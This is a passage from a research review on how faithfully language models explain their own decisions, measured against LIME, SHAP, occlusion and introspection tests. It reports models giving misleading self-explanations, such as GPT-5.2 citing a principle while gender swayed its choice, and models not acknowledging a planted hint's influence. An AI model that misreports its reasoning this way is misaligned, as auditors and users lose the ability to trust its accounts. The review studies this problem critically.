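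ELLMER's success suggests that the important fields are usually in the top half of the models' lists, even if the order is poor. That isn't a demanding standard, because a random half would include the most important field half the time. A comparison with random halves would show how much the self-explanations contribute, but the study doesn't include one.

If a model relies on a field but never ranks it highly in its own explanations, ELLMER drops the field before the search begins, so LEMON or CERTA can't find it. This does little harm when a data engineer wants to know why a model confused two cameras, but it makes ELLMER a poor choice for an auditor who suspects that a model's explanations conceal its use of, say, a person's nationality.

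### LIME on the answer and on the explanation

A model's explanation is often a sentence or two of ordinary text, with no scores to compare with LIME's. Admoni and colleagues found a way to use LIME with such explanations. They had two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. They then gave each model its own answer back, asked "Why did you make that choice?", and had it write five explanations.

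LIME explains a model score, and Admoni and colleagues used the log-probability of a fixed text as that score. They ran LIME once with the answer as the text, to find which words of the question made the answer more likely. They ran it again with each explanation as the text, to find which words made that explanation more likely. The consistency score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists of scores, reported on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All runs used 500 samples and replaced removed tokens with a padding token.

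This approach builds on CC-SHAP, a 2024 method that takes more than four minutes per example and had been tested on only about 100 examples. Admoni and colleagues used LIME and a gradient method instead, which let them cover over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. For the larger model on the commonsense questions, the average score was 18 with LIME and 42 with the gradient method. Elsewhere, averages ranged from 11 to 22 with LIME and from 39 to 46 with the gradient method.

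These numbers measure what influenced the explanation's wording, not whether the explanation is true. For example, a model asked what fills a ship's sails might explain its answer with "The word 'sails' decided it" or "The word 'sails' played no part." Deleting "sails" from the question would make both explanations less likely, because a model is more likely to write a word it has just read. LIME could then give "sails" a high score for both, and they would look equally consistent with the answer even though they contradict each other. A true explanation could also get a low score because it uses few words from the question.

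The gap between 18 and 42 also doesn't show that explanations are more faithful by one standard than by another. LIME's scores contain random error, which lowers their correlation with other scores. The gradient method's scores have no such error, at least for a fixed text. Admoni and colleagues ran LIME only once per text, so we can't compare two runs on the same answer to estimate how high the correlation could get.

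The same problem affects the differences between explanations, because the best and worst of any five noisy scores will differ even if the explanations are equally good. On average, the best of the five scored 32 and the worst scored 5. If LIME scores about 80 tokens per question and the five correlations vary only by chance, the expected gap between best and worst is about 26 points, almost exactly the 27 points the study found.

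Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to be more consistent. For each question, they trained the model to prefer its best explanation to its worst. The larger model's average on the commonsense questions rose from 18.2 to 20.6, while its accuracy hardly changed. Its worst explanations improved from 5.0 to 7.9. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average to 10.7. Training on the preferences improved consistency somewhat on new questions, so LIME's ranking of the explanations can't be pure noise.

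However, the improvements did not carry over from one attribution method to another. After training with the gradient method, one model's LIME score on the commonsense questions was 17.7, the same as before. Admoni and colleagues argue that the training doesn't exploit quirks of the attribution method, because cosine similarity also improved, although the training used only rank correlation. But they calculated both measures from the same attribution scores, so a quirk of LIME could easily have raised both.

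They also report "moderate agreement" between the two methods about which explanations are best. LIME and the gradient method picked the same explanation out of five in about 20% of cases, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%, which is what two random rankings would give on average. A developer who trained a model to write explanations that are more consistent by LIME's measure would therefore have no reason to expect them to be better by any other measure. Three annotators also found the original and retrained models' explanations about equally plausible, with average ratings of 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3.

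### Financial tables

Banks are particularly interested in whether a model can explain itself, because they may have to justify a decision to a regulator or a customer. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, with three to nine billion parameters, on rows from three tables. The models estimated the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would expire.

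AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP, software that computes approximate Shapley values, as the reference. Even a fast version needed about 440 model calls to explain one loan, or 110,000 for a sample of 250 loans. For each numerical column, they checked whether higher values came with higher SHAP scores. They called the column's effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral otherwise.

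In a separate prompt, they gave each model only a column's name and asked whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. Agreement with SHAP averaged between 25% and 57%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a reason. Guessing would give about 33%. Across all 47 columns, the best model, Gemma 2 9B, agreed with SHAP on 27 when it also gave reasons, compared with about 16 for guessing. The other three agreed on between 11 and 21, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

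AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly aware of how they make predictions, but the experiment is too indirect to show that. The second prompt contained no row, values or answer, so the models gave a general opinion about a column instead of explaining a prediction. The prompt also didn't make clear whether a "positive" impact meant a higher probability or a useful column. The study does support the narrower point that a model's general account of what it looks for is a poor guide to what it does with real data. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models rely on words such as "cash" and "profit" in the column names. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels, which would be a good test.

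*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related paper that covers only loans, compared three models' self-explanations with SHAP for two columns, the borrower's credit grade and debt-to-income ratio. All three models answered that more debt makes repayment less likely. SHAP mostly agreed, but for Gemma it showed that high debt ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. For credit grade, the self-explanations matched SHAP in all three models. The abstract states that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but the detailed results show only one clear mismatch in six comparisons. Two columns are too few for the rate of agreement to mean much.

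### Explaining a model whose answer is known

When SHAP and the language model disagree, the finance studies can't show which is wrong. Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*, avoid this problem by using linear additive models. In these models, each column adds its own amount to the score, so the formula gives the correct explanation. If a score is 3 times income minus 2 times debt, then an income of 4 contributes 12 and a debt of 1 contributes −2.

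In work presented at a conference in July 2026, Menevse and colleagues asked language models to explain the predictions of such formulas and compared the results with LIME's. The language models did about as well as LIME when the prompt contained few examples, but they did not consistently recover the true contributions. Adding more examples didn't help, and sometimes made the explanations worse.

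This weakness is surprising because more examples should make the task easier. A linear formula with ten numerical columns has eleven unknowns, so eleven suitable rows with their exact scores are enough to determine it. LIME's regression routinely does this kind of calculation. A language model with a programming tool could presumably run a regression too, instead of estimating the contributions without running code.

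The language model is explaining another model, so these are not self-explanations and don't test whether a language model has special knowledge of its own decisions. But they make it less plausible that a model could produce accurate scores simply by imagining how its output would change, as ChatGPT-5's stories about LIME imply.

### Gradients, relevance and human judgement

In several studies, researchers asked language models for the most important phrases instead of numbers, which is a more natural request for such models. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) did this with two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. The models had to identify the hazard, such as salmonella or undeclared allergens, in 200 food recall titles and judge whether 200 excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers compared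 the phrases the models chose with words that people had highlighted and with the results of three methods that use gradients or attention weights.

On the food recalls, the models' phrases correlated with the human highlights and with one of the gradient methods. On the film reviews, they matched the human highlights in some cases and not at all in others, and did not correlate with any of the three gradient and attention methods. In removal tests, the gradient and attention methods did no better than the models' phrases. Human highlights also did well, although the people who made them knew nothing about the models. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they imitate human judgement, and that human judgement happens to pick out words that the models use.

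The removal tests could hide differences between methods because masking even the whole text often left a model's answer unchanged. When every word of a recall was masked, the smallest model always answered "biological", which was already its answer for 30% of recalls. On film reviews, masking the whole text reversed only about half of the answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to a third task and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They again found the explanations plausible but not fully faithful. This suggests that the earlier result wasn't just due to the models' small size.

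Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, checked self-explanations against relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes credit back through each layer to the input tokens. The self-explanations were about as faithful as relevance propagation and closer to the words people had chosen. Self-explanations and relevance propagation often disagreed, partly because relevance propagation gave high scores to tokens in the instructions, which a fair comparison would leave out.

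### Why some studies find a gap

| Study | Models | Task | Reference | Metric | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teofili and colleagues | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5, Llama 3.1-8B | matching records | LEMON (based on LIME), CERTA | area under the F1 curve, lower is better | 0.15–0.32 for self-explanations of fields, under 0.1 for the references |
| Admoni and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | multiple-choice questions | LIME, a gradient method | rank correlation between influences on answer and explanation, out of 100 | 11–22 with LIME, 39–46 with gradients |
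| AlMarri and colleagues, three tables | four models, 3–9 billion parameters | bankruptcy, loans, licences | SHAP | share of columns with the same direction | 25–57%, with 33% for guessing |
| AlMarri and colleagues, loans only | three models, 7–9 billion parameters | loan repayment | SHAP | direction of two columns | one clear mismatch in six |
| Menevse and colleagues | language models explaining linear models | tables | true contributions, LIME | recovery of the true contributions | similar to LIME with few examples, no better with more |
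| Randl and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3 8B | food recalls, film reviews | gradients, attention, human highlights | correlation, removal test | some correlation on recalls, no gap in removal tests |
| Brandl and Eberle | instruction-tuned language models | text classification in several languages | relevance propagation, human highlights | faithfulness, agreement | similar faithfulness, low agreement |

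Much of the conflict comes from the choice of reference methods. Teofili and colleagues used perturbation methods and a test that removes parts of the input, and they found a large gap. Randl and colleagues used similar tests, but their references were gradient and attention methods, which don't try to predict the effect of removing a word. Such references are easier to match than LEMON or CERTA, so "as good as established methods" can mean quite different things in two papers.

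The task matters too. Most of the words that decide whether a film review is positive are ones any reader would name, so a model can identify them from common knowledge about language. That knowledge helps less when the model compares two camera listings, where its answer may depend on how it weighs a slightly different price against an identical serial number. Randl and colleagues' results fit this account, because the phrases agreed best with the other methods on food recalls, where one or two words usually determine the answer. But no study has varied the task while keeping the models, the reference and the test the same.

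Some tests, like those in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, are also not sensitive enough to detect a gap. In a more sensitive test, the newer models ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both still did worse than LEMON.

Low agreement with a reference is harder to interpret than a poor result in a removal test, because the references disagree with one another. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a conventional credit-risk model. The two methods share eight of their ten most important features, but Kendall's tau for the order of those eight is only 0.43, and LIME's top feature ranks eleventh in SHAP. With SHAP as the reference, a language model that reproduced LIME's list would score 80% if the comparison only counted shared features, but would look unfaithful if it compared their order.

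Researchers could test these explanations of the conflict on Llama 3.1-8B, because its weights are public, which lets them compute every kind of reference on it. They could collect its self-explanations for film reviews and database records, then compare them with LIME, occlusion, a gradient method, a random ranking and a fixed list of likely words or fields. If the self-explanations beat the fixed list on reviews but not on records, the task would be the main reason for the conflict. If they beat it on neither, self-explanations could reach the parity that some studies report without any knowledge of the model's own decisions.

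## What a mismatch with LIME or occlusion shows about a self-explanation

A single mismatch between a self-explanation and LIME can have several causes, and average agreement over thousands of predictions doesn't show which one applies. Suppose a language model labels the review "A moving story and a superb cast." positive and, when asked why, answers that "superb" decided it, but LIME gives "moving" the highest score. The self-explanation may be wrong, but the mismatch could also come from random error, strange inputs, redundant words or a difference in what the two explanations measure. Each possible cause has its own check, and the user should check the others before concluding that the self-explanation is wrong.

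### Checking one disagreement

The mismatch may come from noise in LIME's ranking, which repeated runs with different seeds can test. If "moving" ranks first in all ten runs, noise isn't the reason. If it ranks first in only six, there is hardly a mismatch to explain. The self-explanation needs to be repeated too, because a model that names "superb" in one run may name "moving" in the next.

LIME's scores may reflect how the model reacts to strange fragments such as "A and cast". Replacing "moving" and "superb" one at a time keeps the text natural: "A wartime story and a superb cast." and "A moving story and a British cast." If the first version lowers the probability of "positive" more than the second, "moving" matters more than "superb" in natural text too. Any replacement can also sound positive or negative, so it's best to try several.

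Either word may also be enough without the other, like *a* and *b* in the OR model. To find out, the user can run the model on four versions of the review. The table shows two invented sets of probabilities for "positive".

| Version of the review | If the words are redundant | If "superb" hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| without "superb" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| without "moving" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
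| without both | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the middle column, occlusion ranks "moving" (0.05) above "superb" (0.02), but removing both lowers the probability by 0.55. Either word alone keeps the probability nearly as high as both do together, so the order of the two small scores is no reason to reject the self-explanation.

The explanations may also differ because LIME and occlusion measure the effect of removing words, while the self-explanation is supposed to name what the model relied on. A model might find the most positive word in a review and base its answer on that word alone. If the review contained "superb" and "moving", the model would rely on "superb", but without "superb" it would rely on "moving" and give the same answer. Another model might give that answer whenever it finds either word. The two models' outputs could be identical, so removing words can't show which model produced the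 answer.

The user can at least ask the model which single word, if it were missing, would most lower the probability of "positive", since that is the question occlusion answers. If the model now names "moving", the explanations didn't conflict. A written explanation such as "the reviewer admires the cast" doesn't correspond to any single word. For explanations like this, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answer with the concepts its explanation mentions.

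If the mismatch remains after all these checks, the self-explanation is probably wrong. In the right-hand column of the table, removing "superb" changes almost nothing, whether or not "moving" is present, so it is hard to see how "superb" could have decided that answer. The four runs measure the effects directly, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how well LIME's surrogate fits.

### When the two agree

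Agreement is also ambiguous, because the model may simply have picked the word that any reader would pick.

A second model can serve as an outside observer. It receives the review and the first model's label, and names the word that decided the label. Suppose the first model's choice matches LIME's top word in 120 of 200 reviews, and the second model's choice does so in 116. Nearly all the agreement then comes from reading the review, and the difference of four reviews could easily be chance. The second model should come from a different family and be at least as capable as the first. Otherwise, the first might match LIME more often just because it is better at reading reviews.

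This control works best when the true reasons are hard to guess. In one such experiment, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as flats and holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences depended on five attributes, with random weights that never appeared in the training data. When asked for the weights, the trained models gave numbers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. For untrained models, which could only guess, the correlation was close to zero. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the trained models' correlation to about 0.75, even for kinds of choice that the examples didn't cover.

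Common sense can't explain this result, but the weights describe a lasting preference, not the reasons for one decision. Plunkett and colleagues also note that training may have stored the weights as facts the model can recall.

### The case against the existing tests

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues take three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind such tests and argue that each fails for language models:

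- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But even one model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But changes in spacing, capital letters or a comma can alter a language model's answer.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. But a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows.

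Better tests can address many of these problems. The user can account for randomness by repeating runs or keeping the answer fixed. Removing a word named in the explanation should have a clearly larger effect than harmless edits do. Removing words together as well as separately avoids assuming that their contributions are independent.

The test also works on a model that ignores its input. If a model attributes its answer to "superb" but gives the same answer when all the review's opinion words are removed, the test has shown that the explanation is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

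They also warn that a model may exploit patterns in artificial inputs, for example by preferring text it wrote itself. Using real inputs avoids this, but requires data with suitable pairs of similar inputs.

There is no such remedy when different reasoning leads to the same outputs. As the example of the most positive word showed, testing outputs can refute an explanation but can't fully confirm it.

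*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) raises the more basic objection that self-explanations are outputs like any other and have no privileged status. This is a good reason not to trust them without evidence, but they can still be accurate, and experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. They agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness tests are still needed.

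### Checking a model against its own explanation

Some tests don't use LIME or occlusion scores. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check whether a model behaves as its explanation implies. They ask the model which words are needed to determine a text's sentiment, replace those words with "REDACTED" and ask it to classify the text again, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. They also ask the model to redact the important words itself, or to edit the text so that the label changes.

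The check takes place in a new session because the earlier conversation could otherwise steer the model toward the expected answer. It also doesn't need confidence values, which caused a lot of trouble in the 2023 study of ChatGPT.

In tests of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four datasets, the reliability of self-explanations depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model wrote reliable edits only for film reviews, while its lists of important words were reliable only on two other tasks. All these models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

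Madsen and colleagues consider a pass more informative than a failure, because a model that fails might have given a better explanation with a different prompt. But a pass can also be uninformative. In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked to make a negative review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly the whole review as praise. The new version passed, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about which words had made the original negative.

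The test can also reject a correct list of words, because it measures whether the list is complete. If a model names only "superb" but still classifies the review the same way from "moving" after "superb" is removed, the test rejects the explanation, although "superb" may well have mattered.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, focused on edits that should change the answer. They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The edits usually produced the intended answer, but success varied a lot, and on school mathematics problems most models succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases.

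In one example, a Llama 3.1 model had to change a problem about the weight of a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. This may show poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge. When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, success on the mathematics problems rose sharply, presumably because the model could see the number it was supposed to reach.

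An edit that changes the label is also limited evidence about what the model relied on originally. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" may well turn a positive label negative even if the model had relied on "moving".

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath object in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that comparing two sets of attribution scores never tests the text of the explanation. In their test, the model writes other inputs that would fit its explanation and then answers those too. For example, if it explains a diagnosis by a patient's irregular heartbeat, it invents other patients who would fit the same explanation and diagnoses them. If its diagnoses of them differ, the explanation left something out.

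The paper found the explanations insufficient even though the models had chosen the inputs themselves, and larger models did no better. It also proves that unless an explanation fully determines the output, whether it is sufficient can depend on which inputs the test uses. Choosing those inputs is similar to setting the kernel width in LIME.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues test a model's explanations by checking whether they help an observer predict its other answers. Earlier researchers often added a misleading cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue's influence. But newer models mostly ignore such cues, so there is usually no influence to mention, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

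For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they turned rows from seven tables into short descriptions, for example of a heart patient or an employee. A model answered a yes-or-no question about each case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

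gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has closed 10 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 33%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain (the share of the predictors' mistakes that explanations corrected) ranged from 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the remaining mistakes, but not most. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations reached a gain of 36%, while a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%.

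Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, the model chose to swerve. The first explanation didn't mention gender, but a user who swapped the two groups and ran the model again would have discovered that gender influenced the choice.

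The measure is an average over many cases, so it can't confirm that any one explanation is true. It also can't show which part of an explanation was true. But researchers could use it to compare different kinds of explanation, because they could give the predictors a LIME chart instead of a self-explanation.

Mayne and colleagues also ran the outside-observer control, replacing each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. They used only the best three models of each family.

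| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But explanations from other families achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so a model from another family could supply most of what made the explanations useful.

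Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about themselves in training. The reason could also be simpler. A model that overrates cholesterol as a sign of heart disease would probably mention cholesterol when explaining any model's diagnosis, and that explanation would fit its own diagnoses best. Researchers could test this by telling a model that its answer came from another model. If its explanations were still just as useful, the model wouldn't need to observe its own reasoning to produce them.

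### Training a model on the results of removal

If models don't explain themselves accurately when asked, perhaps they can learn to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used occlusion results as training data. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, then removed only the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result from the question and the hint. They also trained a different model on the same results to serve as an outside observer.

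| Model whose answers are predicted | Predictor | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so it rarely acknowledged that the hint had mattered. Its exact-match rate of 8.9% may exaggerate how badly it did, because other published results for the same model imply a rate of at least 19%. Still, it named the right answer in 35.3% of cases before training and 90.6% afterwards.

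A copy of each model also predicted that model better than the other model did. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that others lack. However, the simplest way to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint is to ignore the hint and answer the question. A copy of Qwen3-8B will usually arrive at the same answer, while Llama will do so only when the two models agree. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call self-simulation, about an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't require the model to inspect how it reached its answer.

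The method's savings in model runs are also limited so far. The training question mentions the hint, so the model doesn't have to find which part of the input mattered. Asking about every word of a 100-word review would take 100 questions, about as many runs as occlusion. The method would save many runs only if a model learned to list the important words in a single answer.

A model trained on removal results will also learn the quirks of the removal rule, such as inflated scores for commas. Its agreement with occlusion would then no longer be independent evidence, so an auditor would need a different test. Li and colleagues want people to check such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

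### Doubts about introspection

Singh and colleagues think researchers have been too quick to credit language models with introspection. They count a model's report as introspective only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and if the model represents those states as its own as well as computing with them.

In some earlier studies, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well or better. In another kind of study, researchers alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did, but they often also reported an alteration when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with some topic, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

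Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their internal computation had changed, and none did better than chance. A simple classifier could detect the change from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tested this, so the information was there even though the models didn't report it. After training, one model's reports were almost perfect.

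In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time in the most favourable setting. However, a simple classifier could locate the disturbance with better-than-chance accuracy even in a network with random weights. The task may therefore be so easy that success is weak evidence that a model can explain its reasoning. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, although this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

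Most of this sceptical work concerns artificial changes to activations, so it doesn't directly show whether a model can name the words behind an ordinary answer. The requirement that a model represent its own states also matters less to someone who only needs a correct list of words, since a list produced by self-simulation would be just as useful.

But how the model produces the list affects how far people can rely on it. A model that has learned to report the influence of hints may have learned only about hints, and it might still fail to report that it used an applicant's nationality. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues proposed testing for this by training a model on one kind of explanation and checking whether other kinds improve too.
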